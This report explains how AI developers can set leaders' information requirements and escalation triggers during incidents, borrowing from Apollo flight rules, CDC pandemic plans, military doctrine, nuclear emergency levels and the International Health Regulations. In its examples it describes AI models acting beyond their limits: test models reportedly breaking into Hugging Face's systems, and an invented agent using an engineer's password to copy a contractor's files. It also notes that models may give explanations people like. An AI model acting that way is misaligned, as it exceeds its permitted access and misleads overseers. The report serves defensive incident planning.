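# Information requirements and escalation triggers for AI developers' leaders during incidents

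## Incidents at an AI developer and the decisions leaders face

At a company that trains and runs AI models, an incident is an event or condition involving an AI system that has caused harm, or could soon cause it, and that calls for a response beyond routine work. Most problems, such as a server crash, a stalled training run or a silly chatbot answer, fall well short of that, and the people on shift deal with them. An incident may require a step they have no authority to take, and the person who does may be asleep or on a plane.

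Hospitals, armed forces, nuclear plants and public health agencies have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers have. They write down in advance what leaders must know, which observations require staff to escalate, and what each level of emergency permits.

AI incidents take several forms. A model may act outside its test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers from training that make up the model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. A customer may misuse a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) says that OpenAI published at least seven reports between February 2024 and June 2025 on people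 who used its models for purposes such as phishing, malware and influence campaigns. A chatbot may also treat its users badly, for instance by encouraging a distressed person's delusions. The definition includes conditions as well as events because harm to users can build up over months with no clear starting point.

### Who is involved, and what only leaders decide

The on-call responder, the employee on duty who receives alerts, is usually the first to learn of an incident and decides what happens next. Specialists support the responder. Security staff deal with intrusion and theft, safety teams monitor how people use released models, and alignment teams study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Lawyers work out whom the company must notify, since the law now requires some reports. Executives oversee these staff, and at some companies a committee of the board of directors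 oversees how the executives handle safety. Titles and the division of responsibilities vary between developers.

Specialists can do a lot without asking anyone. They can block an account, revoke a password or patch a server. The decisions that usually wait for someone senior are to stop a training or test run, to withdraw a released model, to tell the people or companies affected, to tell a regulator, and to inform the public. (After the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI delayed training runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, notified Hugging Face and went public.)

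Withdrawing a model, writing to a regulator and making a public statement all have consequences that a specialist has no authority to accept for the company. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that customers have built on it. A letter to a regulator may lead to an investigation, and nobody can take back a public statement. Stopping a training run is easier to reverse. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it and can usually resume from the last one, so the loss is mostly time on expensive machines. There is therefore a fair case for letting quite junior people stop a run while executives keep the other decisions.

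### The basic terms, in one invented case

An *information requirement* is a piece of information that staff have agreed in advance to give a named leader because a decision depends on it. *Escalation* means passing a matter to someone with more authority or wider responsibility. A *trigger* is a condition, written in advance, that requires staff to escalate once they observe it. A *severity level* is one of a few ranked classes of incident, each tied to particular people, powers and deadlines. A *decision right* is the recognised authority to take a given step, such as stopping a training run or withdrawing a model.

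Suppose that at ten past two on a Saturday morning, a monitor flags that a server holding the weights of an unreleased model has sent 40 gigabytes to an address nobody recognises. The on-call responder thinks this is probably the new backup that an engineer was setting up on Friday afternoon. But the company has a trigger for any transfer of more than 10 gigabytes from such a server to an address off the approved list, even if there is an explanation, so the responder has to phone the security lead within 15 minutes.

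The same page of the plan puts a suspected theft of weights at the second-highest of four severity levels. That level brings in a lawyer as well as the security lead, who has one hour to reach the chief executive. The security lead may also decide to cut the server off from the network, and does so at once. Only the chief executive may decide to tell the government or the public, but that right passes to a deputy if the chief executive does not answer within 20 minutes.

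The chief executive's decision has four information requirements: which model is involved, how much of it has left the company's systems, whether the transfer is still going on, and what an outsider could do with the copy. The security lead starts looking for the answers before calling the chief executive, and says which ones are still unknown.

If the company had written the trigger but not decided who may disconnect the server, the responder would still have woken the security lead. The security lead would have agreed that it looked bad, then started calling people for permission while the transfer continued. Without information requirements, the chief executive would have heard a long account of network logs at three in the morning and then asked four questions that nobody had looked into. The transfer may turn out to be a backup, in which case the company will have woken a few people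 unnecessarily and lost the use of a server for a few hours.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Much of the public discussion of AI incidents leaves out what happens inside the company during an incident. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

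*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust, because companies stop sharing once they fear that a regulator or a competitor will use what they disclose. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to a government body that an event has met set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and often with few facts.

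In the invented case, if another developer had passed on the addresses used by a particular group of hackers months earlier, that would have been information sharing. Cutting off the server was incident response, and notifying a state authority some days later would be incident reporting.

The Forum has run its own information-sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum says the agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms in its first year, but gives no examples. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear.

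The Frontier Model Forum wants reporting rules to use narrow, precise definitions and to leave near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) mostly to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions, but the argument about volume is reasonable.

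A company should probably set its internal threshold for escalating incidents below the legal threshold for reporting them. A near miss may fall far below any legal threshold and still be what a head of research most needs to know about before restarting a run. Filing a report also doesn't stop an incident by itself. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and that requiring a finished analysis of causes by a deadline will lead to premature and unreliable reports.

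Information requirements and escalation triggers are part of incident response, which the brief covers in little detail. The Forum describes technical, legal and security teams leading the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies. It claims that organisations with written playbooks and tested escalation procedures do better than those that improvise, but offers no data to support this. The brief does not specify what executives or a board committee should be told, or when.

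### Why settle these matters beforehand

One reason is the danger of delay. Keyser (1974), in *The Role of Flight Mission Rules in Mission Preparation and Conduct*, a NASA review of the Apollo moon programme, argued that failing to act immediately because nobody had defined who was responsible could be as disastrous as acting wrongly. Another is that the facts arrive slowly. At ten past two nobody knows whether the 40 gigabytes were weights or backups, and they won't know for hours. People who have to argue about what happened and who is in charge at the same time are likely to do both badly.

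Leaders may also be tempted to explain a problem away. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. One of the two central questions in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) was why NASA's managers had concluded that the strike was no threat to the mission, despite their own engineers' concerns. A harmless explanation is always available and often correct, so it is hard to resist when accepting it would let everyone carry on.

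By then, NASA had been writing decisions down before flights for more than thirty years. Apollo astronauts practised moon landings on a jet-and-rocket machine called the lunar landing training vehicle. NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969) for the vehicle set out preplanned decisions "designed to minimize the amount of real-time rationalization required" when something abnormal happened. "Rationalization" here means reasoning through a problem on the spot.

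Some of the rules work as triggers. If the pilot and the flight director lost contact in the air, the pilot landed immediately. Other rules assign decision rights. Either the flight director or the pilot could end the mission early, and the pilot needed only to feel that safe operation was no longer possible. Nobody could add a manoeuvre to the flight plan in real time. NASA thus made it easy for two people to stop a flight and nearly ruled out improvisation. The case for letting junior staff stop a training run is similar.

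Keyser describes how one such rule came about before the Apollo 11 moon landing. Planners found that for some landing sites the lander would lose its data link with Earth between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The programme office ruled out altering the lander because of weight, schedule and cost. The crew thought voice contact was enough, but flight controllers wanted data all the way down and wanted the crew to turn the lander so that its antenna pointed at Earth.

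After simulations, they agreed that controllers on the ground didn't need constant data, but did need enough to make each decision to continue the descent. Under the final rule, if all data failed early in the powered descent, the crew were to abort and dock with the mother ship. If it failed after a late point called low gate, they were to continue and land. Because the same fault required opposite actions only a few minutes apart, it was better to decide on the response before the descent began.

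Controllers drafted the specific rules and managers reviewed them before each flight, so the managers had in effect already made many of their decisions. International Space Station crews are still subject to flight rules under a code of conduct in the US Code of Federal Regulations.

Keyser estimates that about 80 percent of the problems that arose in flight during Apollo, large and small, already had a documented course of action. The figure is rounded and comes from inside NASA, and Keyser does not explain how the problems were counted. There is little reason to expect the same share at an AI developer. Apollo's engineers knew their hardware in detail, began analysing how it might fail about two years before the first launch of a new programme, and tested the rules in simulations for the last 90 days before lift-off.

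The main objection is that plans written in advance cover only what their writers thought of, and the worst incidents may be ones nobody foresaw. Keyser's answer is that crews and controllers readily solved the other 20 percent, using the habits of reasoning they had formed while writing the rules. Keyser still thought solving problems this way was second best, because it left little or no time to review or rehearse the solution.

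NASA also wrote rules that could apply to problems whose cause nobody had foreseen. The training vehicle's flight director had to end the mission on seeing any unusual situation, and the rule listed leaks, fire, smoke and odd attitudes only as examples. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) allowed the flight director, after analysing the flight, to take any action necessary to complete the mission successfully.

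We can't tell from Apollo whether a list of triggers makes people less alert to problems that aren't on it. A responder who finds no match on the list has a written reason to take no further action. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are more relevant to this question than the moon landings, because nobody can list the ways a trained model might fail as engineers could for a fuel valve, and because some harm to users builds up without a single event that would set off an alarm.

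## Listing in advance what leaders need to know

A company can list in advance the few decisions its leaders may face when a model fails. Information requirements start from those decisions, so they can be useful even when nobody expected the failure. Public health agencies and armed forces have long experience of writing these requirements, though their methods differ.

### The CDC director's list

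The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called its version the Director's Critical Information Requirements. According to CDC's *Division of Emergency Operations (DEO) Project Review* (2012), the list set out what the director needed to know and how urgently staff had to report it. Staff had to report some items by both phone and email at any hour, while others could wait for the working day.

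The requirements had two tiers. Standing requirements were broad categories that applied at all times, and staff posted them in the agency's emergency operations center. Incident-specific requirements usually narrowed one of those categories for a particular outbreak or disaster. CDC's scientists wrote the incident-specific requirements, which had to include the key decisions the director was likely to make. The standing list also depended on who was director, and the reviewers' briefing papers included standing requirements for Julie Gerberding and for a later director, Thomas Frieden.

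In January 2008 CDC built the list into its plan for an influenza pandemic. CDC's *Annex A (DEOC Task Organization)* (2008) describes three modes of work. In watch mode, watch officers working in shifts monitored possible incidents around the clock. When an event on the director's list occurred, the agency moved to alert mode, in which staff increased contact with outside agencies, planned for that particular event and took the first steps of a response. Response mode, with a central team in charge, followed once staff had confirmed a listed event that might threaten public health. (CDC also ranked its responses in three levels of staffing.)

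Alert mode did not require confirmation, so the agency could start preparing while laboratories were still testing samples. The director or a delegate chose the mode after hearing the first information. The specialists and coordinators involved had to be on a conference call within 20 minutes of the duty officer's first attempt to reach them.

CDC's *Annex N (Reports and Products)* (2008) made the incident manager responsible for tracking every item on the list during a response and for getting any report on a listed item to the director immediately. Routine reports went out once a day.

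CDC used the list for months during the 2009 outbreak of H1N1, a new strain of influenza. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* (Ansell and Keller, 2014) reports that within two weeks of finding the first two cases, CDC had published a report on them, sent teams to two states and fully activated its emergency operations. It still didn't know how severe the virus was or how far it had spread. Six months into the outbreak, a giant screen in the operations center still showed the director's "information needs" beside news feeds and maps.

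Staff had a clear process for drafting the list, and the director accepted the first version. As the outbreak developed, staff added and dropped items and reviewed the list periodically. The reviewers, who examined the lists from April to November 2009, thought CDC's process could serve as a model for other agencies. Their findings don't name the items that were added or dropped, so an outsider can't judge whether staff chose well.

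CDC's *Annex B (Disease Intelligence)* (2008) gives a better idea of how such a list might change. It sets questions for the agency's analysts, partly to supply the director's list, and replaces them as a pandemic develops. Before a pandemic there are four questions, mostly about infected birds and farm animals. In the alert period there are six, including which countries have confirmed human cases. In a full pandemic there are ten, including where the wave is rising or falling and how many CDC staff are absent, and none are about birds. The drawback is that the number of questions more than doubles when everyone is busier.

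### What the 2011 review found

Seven reviewers met in Atlanta for two and a half days in January 2010. Two sat on the board that advises CDC's preparedness office, and the other five came from outside it. They based their judgement on presentations, panels, documents and a staff survey, and did not measure whether the list helped the director decide faster or better.

The reviewers found the requirements clear and actionable. The list let leaders concentrate on what they thought crucial each day. Because everyone knew the standing items and how to pass the information on, staff didn't have to guess what the director wanted to know. The director had also endorsed the list, and the reviewers thought the director's support was critical.

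The reviewers' doubts are more useful to anyone copying the scheme. Public health emergencies change constantly, and the list might not adapt quickly enough. The emergency staff who wrote it might not agree with the agency's leaders about what was important. Leaders might receive so much information that they tuned it out. The reviewers also warned against using the list in place of other lines of communication.

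The reviewers recommended that CDC write a separate list for each event, named after the event, with input from the specialists working in the operations center. Staff should keep refining the items, including the rule for when to phone the director. Each change should come with a plan for telling people about it and reviewing it later. The reviewers also wanted the director's office to tell the operations center what information it considered most important.

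The review was slow. The board approved it in April 2011, fifteen months after the meeting, and the report is dated March 2012. If an AI developer revised its list that slowly, it would be using questions about models it had already retired.

Disagreement between staff and leaders over what matters is probably the hardest of these problems to fix, because leaders know more about which decisions they are likely to face and specialists know more about what could go wrong. It makes sense for specialists to draft the list and the leader to approve it, but an executive with the final say can leave out a subject that would be awkward to hear about. At an AI developer, the board could guard against this by keeping the right to add items that executives cannot remove.

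### How commanders and emergency managers do it

The US armed forces use a similar tool, the commander's critical information requirement. NDU Press (2024) quotes joint doctrine, which defines these requirements as "elements of information the commander identifies as being critical to timely decision making". The list consists of priority intelligence requirements, which cover the adversary and the surroundings, and friendly force information requirements, which cover the commander's own forces and whatever supports them.

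At an AI developer, the first part would cover the model or the intruder, and what it has reached. The second part, which is easy to overlook when adapting the idea, would cover the company's own ability to respond, such as whether the engineers with the right access are awake and whether the control for stopping a run works.

Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020) gives practical advice from the staff who train US joint headquarters, though it isn't official policy. During planning, before the operation starts, intelligence officers propose questions about the adversary, planners propose questions about their own side, and the commander approves both. A command can also add its own category of questions. In 2010 the NATO-led joint command in Afghanistan added questions about the host nation, because it had to work with the Afghan government. An AI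 developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might add questions about that company.

Joint Staff J7 keeps these requirements separate from "wake-up criteria", the events for which staff wake the commander. It argues that such events are often tactical and distract commanders from the decisions that belong at their level. CDC combined the two in one list, which covered both what the director needed to know (information requirements) and when to phone (triggers).

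Separate lists of escalation triggers and information requirements seem better for an AI developer, because a trigger needs no further attention once the responder has escalated the incident, while staff may have to return to an information requirement for days.

Joint Staff J7 also advises commanders who delegate a decision to delegate the information requirement with it. If they still demand the information themselves, subordinates have more reports to write and act more slowly. In the case of the 40 gigabytes, the security lead could cut the server off without asking, so the chief executive didn't need to hear about network routes first.

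This is hard in practice. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) reports that in several large exercises, staffs often failed to provide the information their commanders needed to decide. Joint Staff J7 concedes that senior commanders cannot foresee all their decisions, and that much of what prompts the major ones comes from conversations and long assessments rather than from the operations floor.

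Emergency managers use a broader term, essential elements of information, for what people across a whole response need to know. CDC's 2008 pandemic plan lists three groups of these: who is ill and how the virus is spreading and changing; what staff and supplies are available and where; and whether measures such as quarantine and vaccination are working or causing harm.

These elements serve everyone in the response, and the plan doesn't tie each one to a particular leader's decision. An AI developer would probably keep this kind of information in a shared incident log and pull out the few answers a leader is waiting for.

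### Working back from the decisions

An AI developer can begin by listing the decisions that a leader must make, such as withdrawing a released model. The list should also include restarting a stopped run, which is easy to forget.

The next step is to ask what would change each decision. A quick test is to imagine two opposite answers to a proposed question. If the leader would do the same thing after either, the question should come off the list for that decision. For example, "Why did the model do it?" can wait in the first hour, because the leader would stop the run whatever the reason. It matters a great deal when the leader has to decide whether to restart.

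This test is stricter than Joint Staff J7 would like, because J7 also wants the list to improve commanders' general understanding. That is reasonable for a headquarters that runs a campaign for months. But in the first hours of an incident, a leader who receives a lot of background may miss the one fact that matters. A daily briefing can provide the background instead.

Each item that passes the test then needs five entries:

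- The source is the log, record or person that can supply the answer. If nobody can name one, staff won't be able to answer the question during an incident either.
- The owner is the role responsible for finding out, with a deputy.
- The recipient is the leader who takes the decision.
- The deadline is when the first answer is due, even if that answer is "we don't know yet".
- The next update is when the owner reports again, whether or not anything has changed.

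The deadline for an answer should depend on when leaders need to make the decision, rather than on how long a thorough analysis would take. Suppose a company wants to warn any affected outsider within three hours, and the lawyer and chief executive need an hour to decide and write the message. They need the first answer within two hours. Setting the deadline at one hour leaves time to correct a mistake.

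Suppose a developer is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. One evening the agent logs in to a contractor's storage server with an engineer's password that nobody gave it. An incident lead manages the response. The on-call responder may stop that run without asking anyone. The head of research decides what to do about other runs and whether to restart, and the chief executive decides what to do about released models and whether to notify people outside the company.

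*Illustration only: information requirements for an agent that has acted outside its limits. The company is invented, and times run from the first escalation.*

| What the leader must know | Decision it could change | Source | Owner | Recipient | First answer | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system still acting, and where? | Stop all runs of the model | Run controls, network logs | On-call responder | Head of research | 15 minutes | Every 30 minutes until it stops |
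| Can we still stop and isolate it? | Call in more staff or cut off the whole cluster | Staff rota, test of the stop control | Infrastructure lead | Head of research | 30 minutes | Each change of shift |
| Are people or companies outside affected? | Warn them | Outgoing traffic, list of contractors | Security lead | Chief executive | 1 hour | Every 2 hours |
| Do customers use this model or a close relative? | Restrict or withdraw a released model | Release records | Safety lead | Chief executive | 1 hour | After tests on the released model, or at 09:00 |
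| Is containment confirmed, and by what check? | Keep the shutdown or widen it | Test by someone who did not do the blocking | Security lead | Head of research | 2 hours | Every 2 hours until confirmed |
| Would we have noticed the same behaviour in other runs? | Pause runs with poor monitoring | Record of which runs had full logging | Alignment lead | Head of research | 4 hours | Daily |
| Have any legal deadlines started? | Tell a regulator | Lawyers' checklist | Head of legal | Chief executive | 4 hours | Daily |
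| What remains unknown, and when will we know? | Decide now or wait | Reports from the other owners | Incident lead | Both leaders | 1 hour | With every report |

Changing the engineer's password is a good first step in containment, but someone should then try the old password to confirm that it fails, and check whether the agent used any other account. Someone other than whoever blocked the account should do this, because engineers who have just blocked an account tend to assume that the block worked.

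The question about noticing the same behaviour elsewhere is based on one in CDC's pandemic plan, about whether surveillance was sensitive enough for an absence of reported disease to be meaningful. If half of a developer's test runs lacked full logging, finding no other cases is only weak evidence that the behaviour didn't occur in that half.

The company should also agree in advance what leaders will assume until a question is answered. Otherwise, people may treat an unanswered question as good news. A cautious company would assume that the agent is still acting, that someone outside is affected and that containment has failed. These assumptions justify steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing runs or phoning the contractor, but not announcing a breach that may not have happened.

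### The first report

Staff have to send the first report before they have most of these answers. CDC's form for urgent news, the spot report, covers who, what, when, where, why and how, with minimal analysis. It also includes what staff are already doing and the name and number of a contact. Staff should send it without waiting for a full plan of action, which can follow in a longer report.

An AI developer could use a similar form, but asking "why" in the first 15 minutes is risky because it encourages responders to guess, and more senior people may repeat the guess as fact. In the 40-gigabyte case, the responder thought the transfer was probably a backup. A good form would list that under "inferred", so the chief executive could see that nobody had checked it.

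An AI developer should also let the responder send the first report without approval. CDC required the incident manager to approve a spot report before it went out, but at an AI developer there may be no incident manager yet when the responder first reports.

CDC's form for decision memos has a grid on which staff rate each source's reliability, from very high to very low. A simpler version would suit the "observed" part of a first report. A network log that the model couldn't alter deserves more trust than an engineer's memory. The model's own explanation deserves little trust, because the model may be wrong about what it did or may have learned to give answers that people like.

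*Illustration only: a first-report template, filled in for the invented case.*

| Heading | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sender | When the report went out, who sent it and how to reach them | 19:58, on-call responder, direct line |
| Observed | What a person saw or a log recorded, with the source and its reliability | At 19:42 the agent logged in to a contractor's server with an engineer's password and copied 12 files (network log, high) |
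| Inferred | What staff conclude, why, and what would prove them wrong | The agent probably found the password in a settings file it read at 19:40. Wrong if that file contains no password |
| Unknown | Open questions, each with an owner and a time | Did the agent use the password elsewhere? What is in the files? (security lead, 20:45) |
| Done so far | Steps taken, and whether anyone has tested them | The responder stopped the run at 19:51 and changed the password at 19:55. Nobody has tried the old one |
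| Decision needed | Who must decide what, and by when | Chief executive to decide by 22:00 whether to warn the contractor tonight |
| Next report | A fixed time | 20:30, or at once if the agent acts again |

Later reports can keep the same headings and move items between them. If the settings file turns out to contain no password, the next report should say that the earlier inference was wrong, or some readers will go on believing it.

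### How long the list may be, and how it goes stale

Such a list can grow long. Thailand's Department of Disease Control devotes the first fourteen pages of *เงื่อนไขการตรวจสอบข่าวของกรมควบคุมโรค* (roughly, its criteria for verifying reports of outbreaks) to communicable diseases alone. The document uses CDC's term for the events that staff must report to executives within 30 minutes. It lists these in one column and the criteria for the department's specialists in another. An outbreak of influenza-like illness in a barracks, school or prison meets the specialists' criteria at 20 patients and the executives' at 100. Staff must report any suspected case of anthrax to executives, but the executives' column has no entry for measles or whooping cough.

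A list like this can still work because executives don't have to read it. Staff look up the disease they are dealing with. The list is a set of triggers, and it can be long if staff can find the right entry quickly.

A leader's list of information requirements has to be short, because one person must take in all the answers. Eight questions, each updated every two hours, would produce 48 answers in twelve hours. The incident lead can reduce the load by combining answers into one message at fixed times, as in CDC's plan to brief its director by 09:00 and again by 18:00. Neither CDC's reviewers nor Joint Staff J7 recommends a maximum number of questions. Eight for each kind of incident is probably close to the limit, and anyone who proposes a ninth should have to say which question it would replace.

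Even a short list goes out of date. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation daily during an exercise but did not deliberately revisit its planning assumptions or ask whether its questions still fitted the operation. After a review partway through, its leaders ordered a fresh look at what they needed to know about their own forces, and the staff at first struggled with how to approach it.

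The Army's planning manual ties each requirement to one commander and one operation, so the list would lapse when either changes. CDC carried its standing items over from one incident to the next, which saves work but makes it easier for an old item to stay on the list unnoticed.

At an AI developer, many of the reasons the list goes out of date will be mundane. Engineers retire a log that an item depends on, an item's owner changes jobs, or a reorganisation gives a decision to a committee. New models also make items outdated. "Is the agent still running?" is a sensible question about one agent, but less so about four hundred copies that share work and start more copies.

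A developer should review the list after each incident and whenever it releases a new model, changes who has authority over a decision, or appoints a new leader. During an incident, someone can note every question a leader asks that isn't on the list and every listed answer that no leader uses. These notes take little effort to keep and give the next reviewers evidence to work with.

Someone must also maintain the list as a whole. At CDC, the operations branch is the round-the-clock contact point for emergencies and also alerts the agency's leaders. An AI developer could give the job to the team that runs its on-call rota, because its members will use the list at night. When they change an item, they need to tell every owner and recipient and remove the old copies. Otherwise, the next responder may send the answer to an executive who has left.

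## Writing triggers that staff can apply in minutes

Leaders get information about an incident only after someone escalates it, and at night the on-call responder has to make that decision alone. Each trigger must therefore be a question the responder can answer within minutes from the available evidence. US nuclear plants mostly use instrument readings as triggers. National health authorities use a short list of diseases and four broad questions, which officials often answer differently from one another.

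### Emergency action levels at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade body, publishes model triggers that each plant adapts to its own instruments. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012) distinguishes the *initiating condition*, which is the event or state that matters, from the *emergency action level*, which is an observable threshold that shows the condition exists. One initiating condition is a release of radioactive gas that would expose someone outside the plant to more than 100 millirem, roughly the dose from ten chest X-rays.

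There are three thresholds for this release, and meeting any one is enough: a listed radiation monitor reads above a set value for 15 minutes, a calculation using the actual weather gives a dose above the limit, or a survey team measures a dose above the limit outside. Writing down the condition as well as the thresholds helps when equipment fails, because staff who know what condition a threshold indicates can look for other evidence of it.

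Every initiating condition belongs to one of four emergency classes.

*The US nuclear emergency classes, simplified from NEI's guidance, with two of the routes into each. Doses are to a person outside the plant.*

| Class | Meaning | Barriers | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | The plant may be becoming less safe | Not used | Not used since 2024 |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or may do | Fuel cladding or coolant system lost or potentially lost | Over 10 millirem |
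| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Any two barriers lost or potentially lost | Over 100 millirem |
| General Emergency | The core is melting or about to, and containment may fail | Two barriers lost, and the third lost or potentially lost | Over 1,000 millirem |

The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the coolant system (the reactor vessel and its pipes) and the containment building. For each barrier, a table lists the signs that it is lost or potentially lost. Operators look for the signs, count the affected barriers and read off the class.

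Suppose a cooling pipe in a pressurised-water reactor leaks and operators cannot isolate the leak. If they need a standby pump to keep up with it, the coolant-system barrier is potentially lost and they declare an Alert. If they then need the emergency cooling system, the barrier is lost, but the emergency class stays at Alert because no other barrier is affected.

Next, sensors above the core pass a set temperature. The cladding is now potentially lost too, and because two barriers are affected, operators declare a Site Area Emergency. At a higher temperature the cladding is lost, and if pressure in the containment building also passes its limit, operators declare a General Emergency. No one has to detect radiation outside the plant or work out why the pipe broke before making any of these declarations.

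The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of operators having the readings. Plants must also be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as it stood in July 2026, requires a plant to notify the NRC immediately after those authorities, and within an hour of the declaration.

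NEI warns that the first 15 minutes are not a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid a declaration. But if an operator acts promptly and does fix it before the declaration, the plant may not have to declare, so there is an obvious temptation to wait. (These rules may change. Power Magazine dates a broad NRC proposal to 1 July 2026, and the NRC describes it as making performance-based emergency planning available to all reactor types.)

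The guidance also settles several points that people might otherwise argue about during an emergency. If nobody knows when a release began, operators assume it has already lasted as long as the trigger requires. If the plant is about to cross a threshold, the person in charge declares an emergency as though it already had. An expected reading from planned work is not an emergency, provided the work goes to plan. An AI developer needs a similar exception for tests in which its own staff attack a model or a server, because responders will otherwise get used to ignoring the trigger.

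### Triggers that plants couldn't use

NEI revised its triggers in 2024, and the NRC now lists the new version as an acceptable way to meet its rules. NEI (2024) summarizes the changes and gives reasons for them that are useful to anyone writing new triggers.

One old trigger depended on a sample of liquid waste, which staff would probably have had to collect in the field and analyse in a laboratory. This could take several hours. NEI deleted the trigger because nobody could assess it within 15 minutes, and because other triggers would cover any release large enough to matter.

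Another trigger depended on the water level in a pipe while the reactor was shut down. At many plants, the temporary gauge couldn't read low enough or became unreliable near the bottom of its range. Under the new trigger, operators act if falling water has stopped the cooling flow for more than 30 minutes, which they can see from the control room. NEI accepted a somewhat later warning so that every plant could observe the trigger.

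NEI also wrote a backup earthquake trigger for when the seismic instruments are out of service. It is met if control room staff feel the shaking and the shift manager confirms the earthquake by some suitable means. For every trigger, an AI developer should ask what the responder will do if the log it relies on is missing.

Other triggers, including an unplanned 15-minute loss of control room readings, were removed because NEI judged the risk too low to justify an emergency. The industry benefits from declaring fewer emergencies, but NEI's argument is reasonable for a plant with other instruments and trained operators who can walk over and look at the equipment. An AI developer whose monitoring fails may have no other way to see what a model is doing, so it should keep a trigger for loss of monitoring.

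The 2012 guidance warns against thresholds such as "off-scale high", because a broken instrument can give the same reading. At an AI developer, a dashboard showing no alerts could mean that the models are behaving as intended or that the monitor has crashed.

### Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations

Health officials can't rely on a fixed set of instruments, because the next outbreak may involve a new disease. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, therefore combines a short list of diseases with general questions.

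Four diseases always require notification to the World Health Organization (WHO), even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For a longer list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They use the same questions for any other event that might concern other countries, including one of unknown cause:

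- Is the effect on people's health serious?
- Is what has happened unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. If not, officials reassess the event as they learn more.

The West African Ebola epidemic shows that an alert can go out before anyone knows the cause. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March 2014. A laboratory in France identified the virus about a week later, and on 23 March WHO reported an outbreak with 49 cases and 29 deaths.

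Ebola was on the longer list, but that didn't help on 13 March, when some people suspected Lassa fever. The questions were more useful. The disease was serious because it killed many of its patients, and doctors had good reason to call it unusual because they couldn't identify it. Those two answers were enough to require notification without a laboratory result. An official could also have answered yes to the question about spread, because the district was close to Liberia and Sierra Leone.

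In the text published by the Council of the EU, which includes the 2024 amendments, a country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information. The weakness of this deadline is that the notification article doesn't limit how long the assessment can take, although a separate annex on national capacities calls for countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

WHO (2023) lists proposals from Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand for a 48-hour limit on assessment, starting when the national contact point received the information. The amended article does not include this limit. An AI developer should count its deadline from when the alert appears, because a slow assessment can otherwise postpone the deadline for days.

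### How far officials agree on the answers

Haustein and colleagues tested the procedure in *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*, published in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. In 2009 they sent ten fictitious events to the national contact points of 193 countries and asked which ones Annex 2 required them to notify. About 74 percent replied. An expert panel assessed the same events independently.

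The officials' median agreement was 78 percent, but agreement varied widely between events. On six events, 76 to 91 percent of officials agreed, and the majority favored notifying. On the other four, only 54 to 60 percent agreed, which is little better than chance.

The comparison with the expert panel was similar. A median of 82 percent of officials agreed with the panel on events it considered notifiable, compared with a median of 51 percent on events it considered not notifiable. The officials were therefore good at recognizing notifiable events but much worse at ruling out others. The researchers recommended more guidance, more specific criteria and clearer definitions.

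This is a fairly good result for an internal trigger, because an unnecessary phone call usually does less harm than a missed incident. But the officials were answering a questionnaire, and reporting a fictitious outbreak has no consequences. A government that reports a real one may lose tourists and exports, so an official who could reasonably answer either way might be more inclined to say no. We can't tell from the study how often that happens. A responder at an AI developer who has to wake an executive may feel similar pressure, though on a smaller scale.

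People who write triggers for AI models tend to use words that leave room for disagreement, such as "serious", "unusual" and "significant".

### Thresholds in numbers

Triggers can use numbers instead of such words. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, a firm must decide whether a computer failure or attack is a "major" incident that it has to report.

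An incident meets the client test if it affects more than 10 percent of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them. It meets the duration test if it lasts more than 24 hours, or if a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours. It meets the cost test if losses exceed, or are likely to exceed, €100,000. There are also tests for reputation, lost data and spread across countries.

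An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets two of the six tests. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is major without a second test. (DORA also has a rule for adding related incidents together.)

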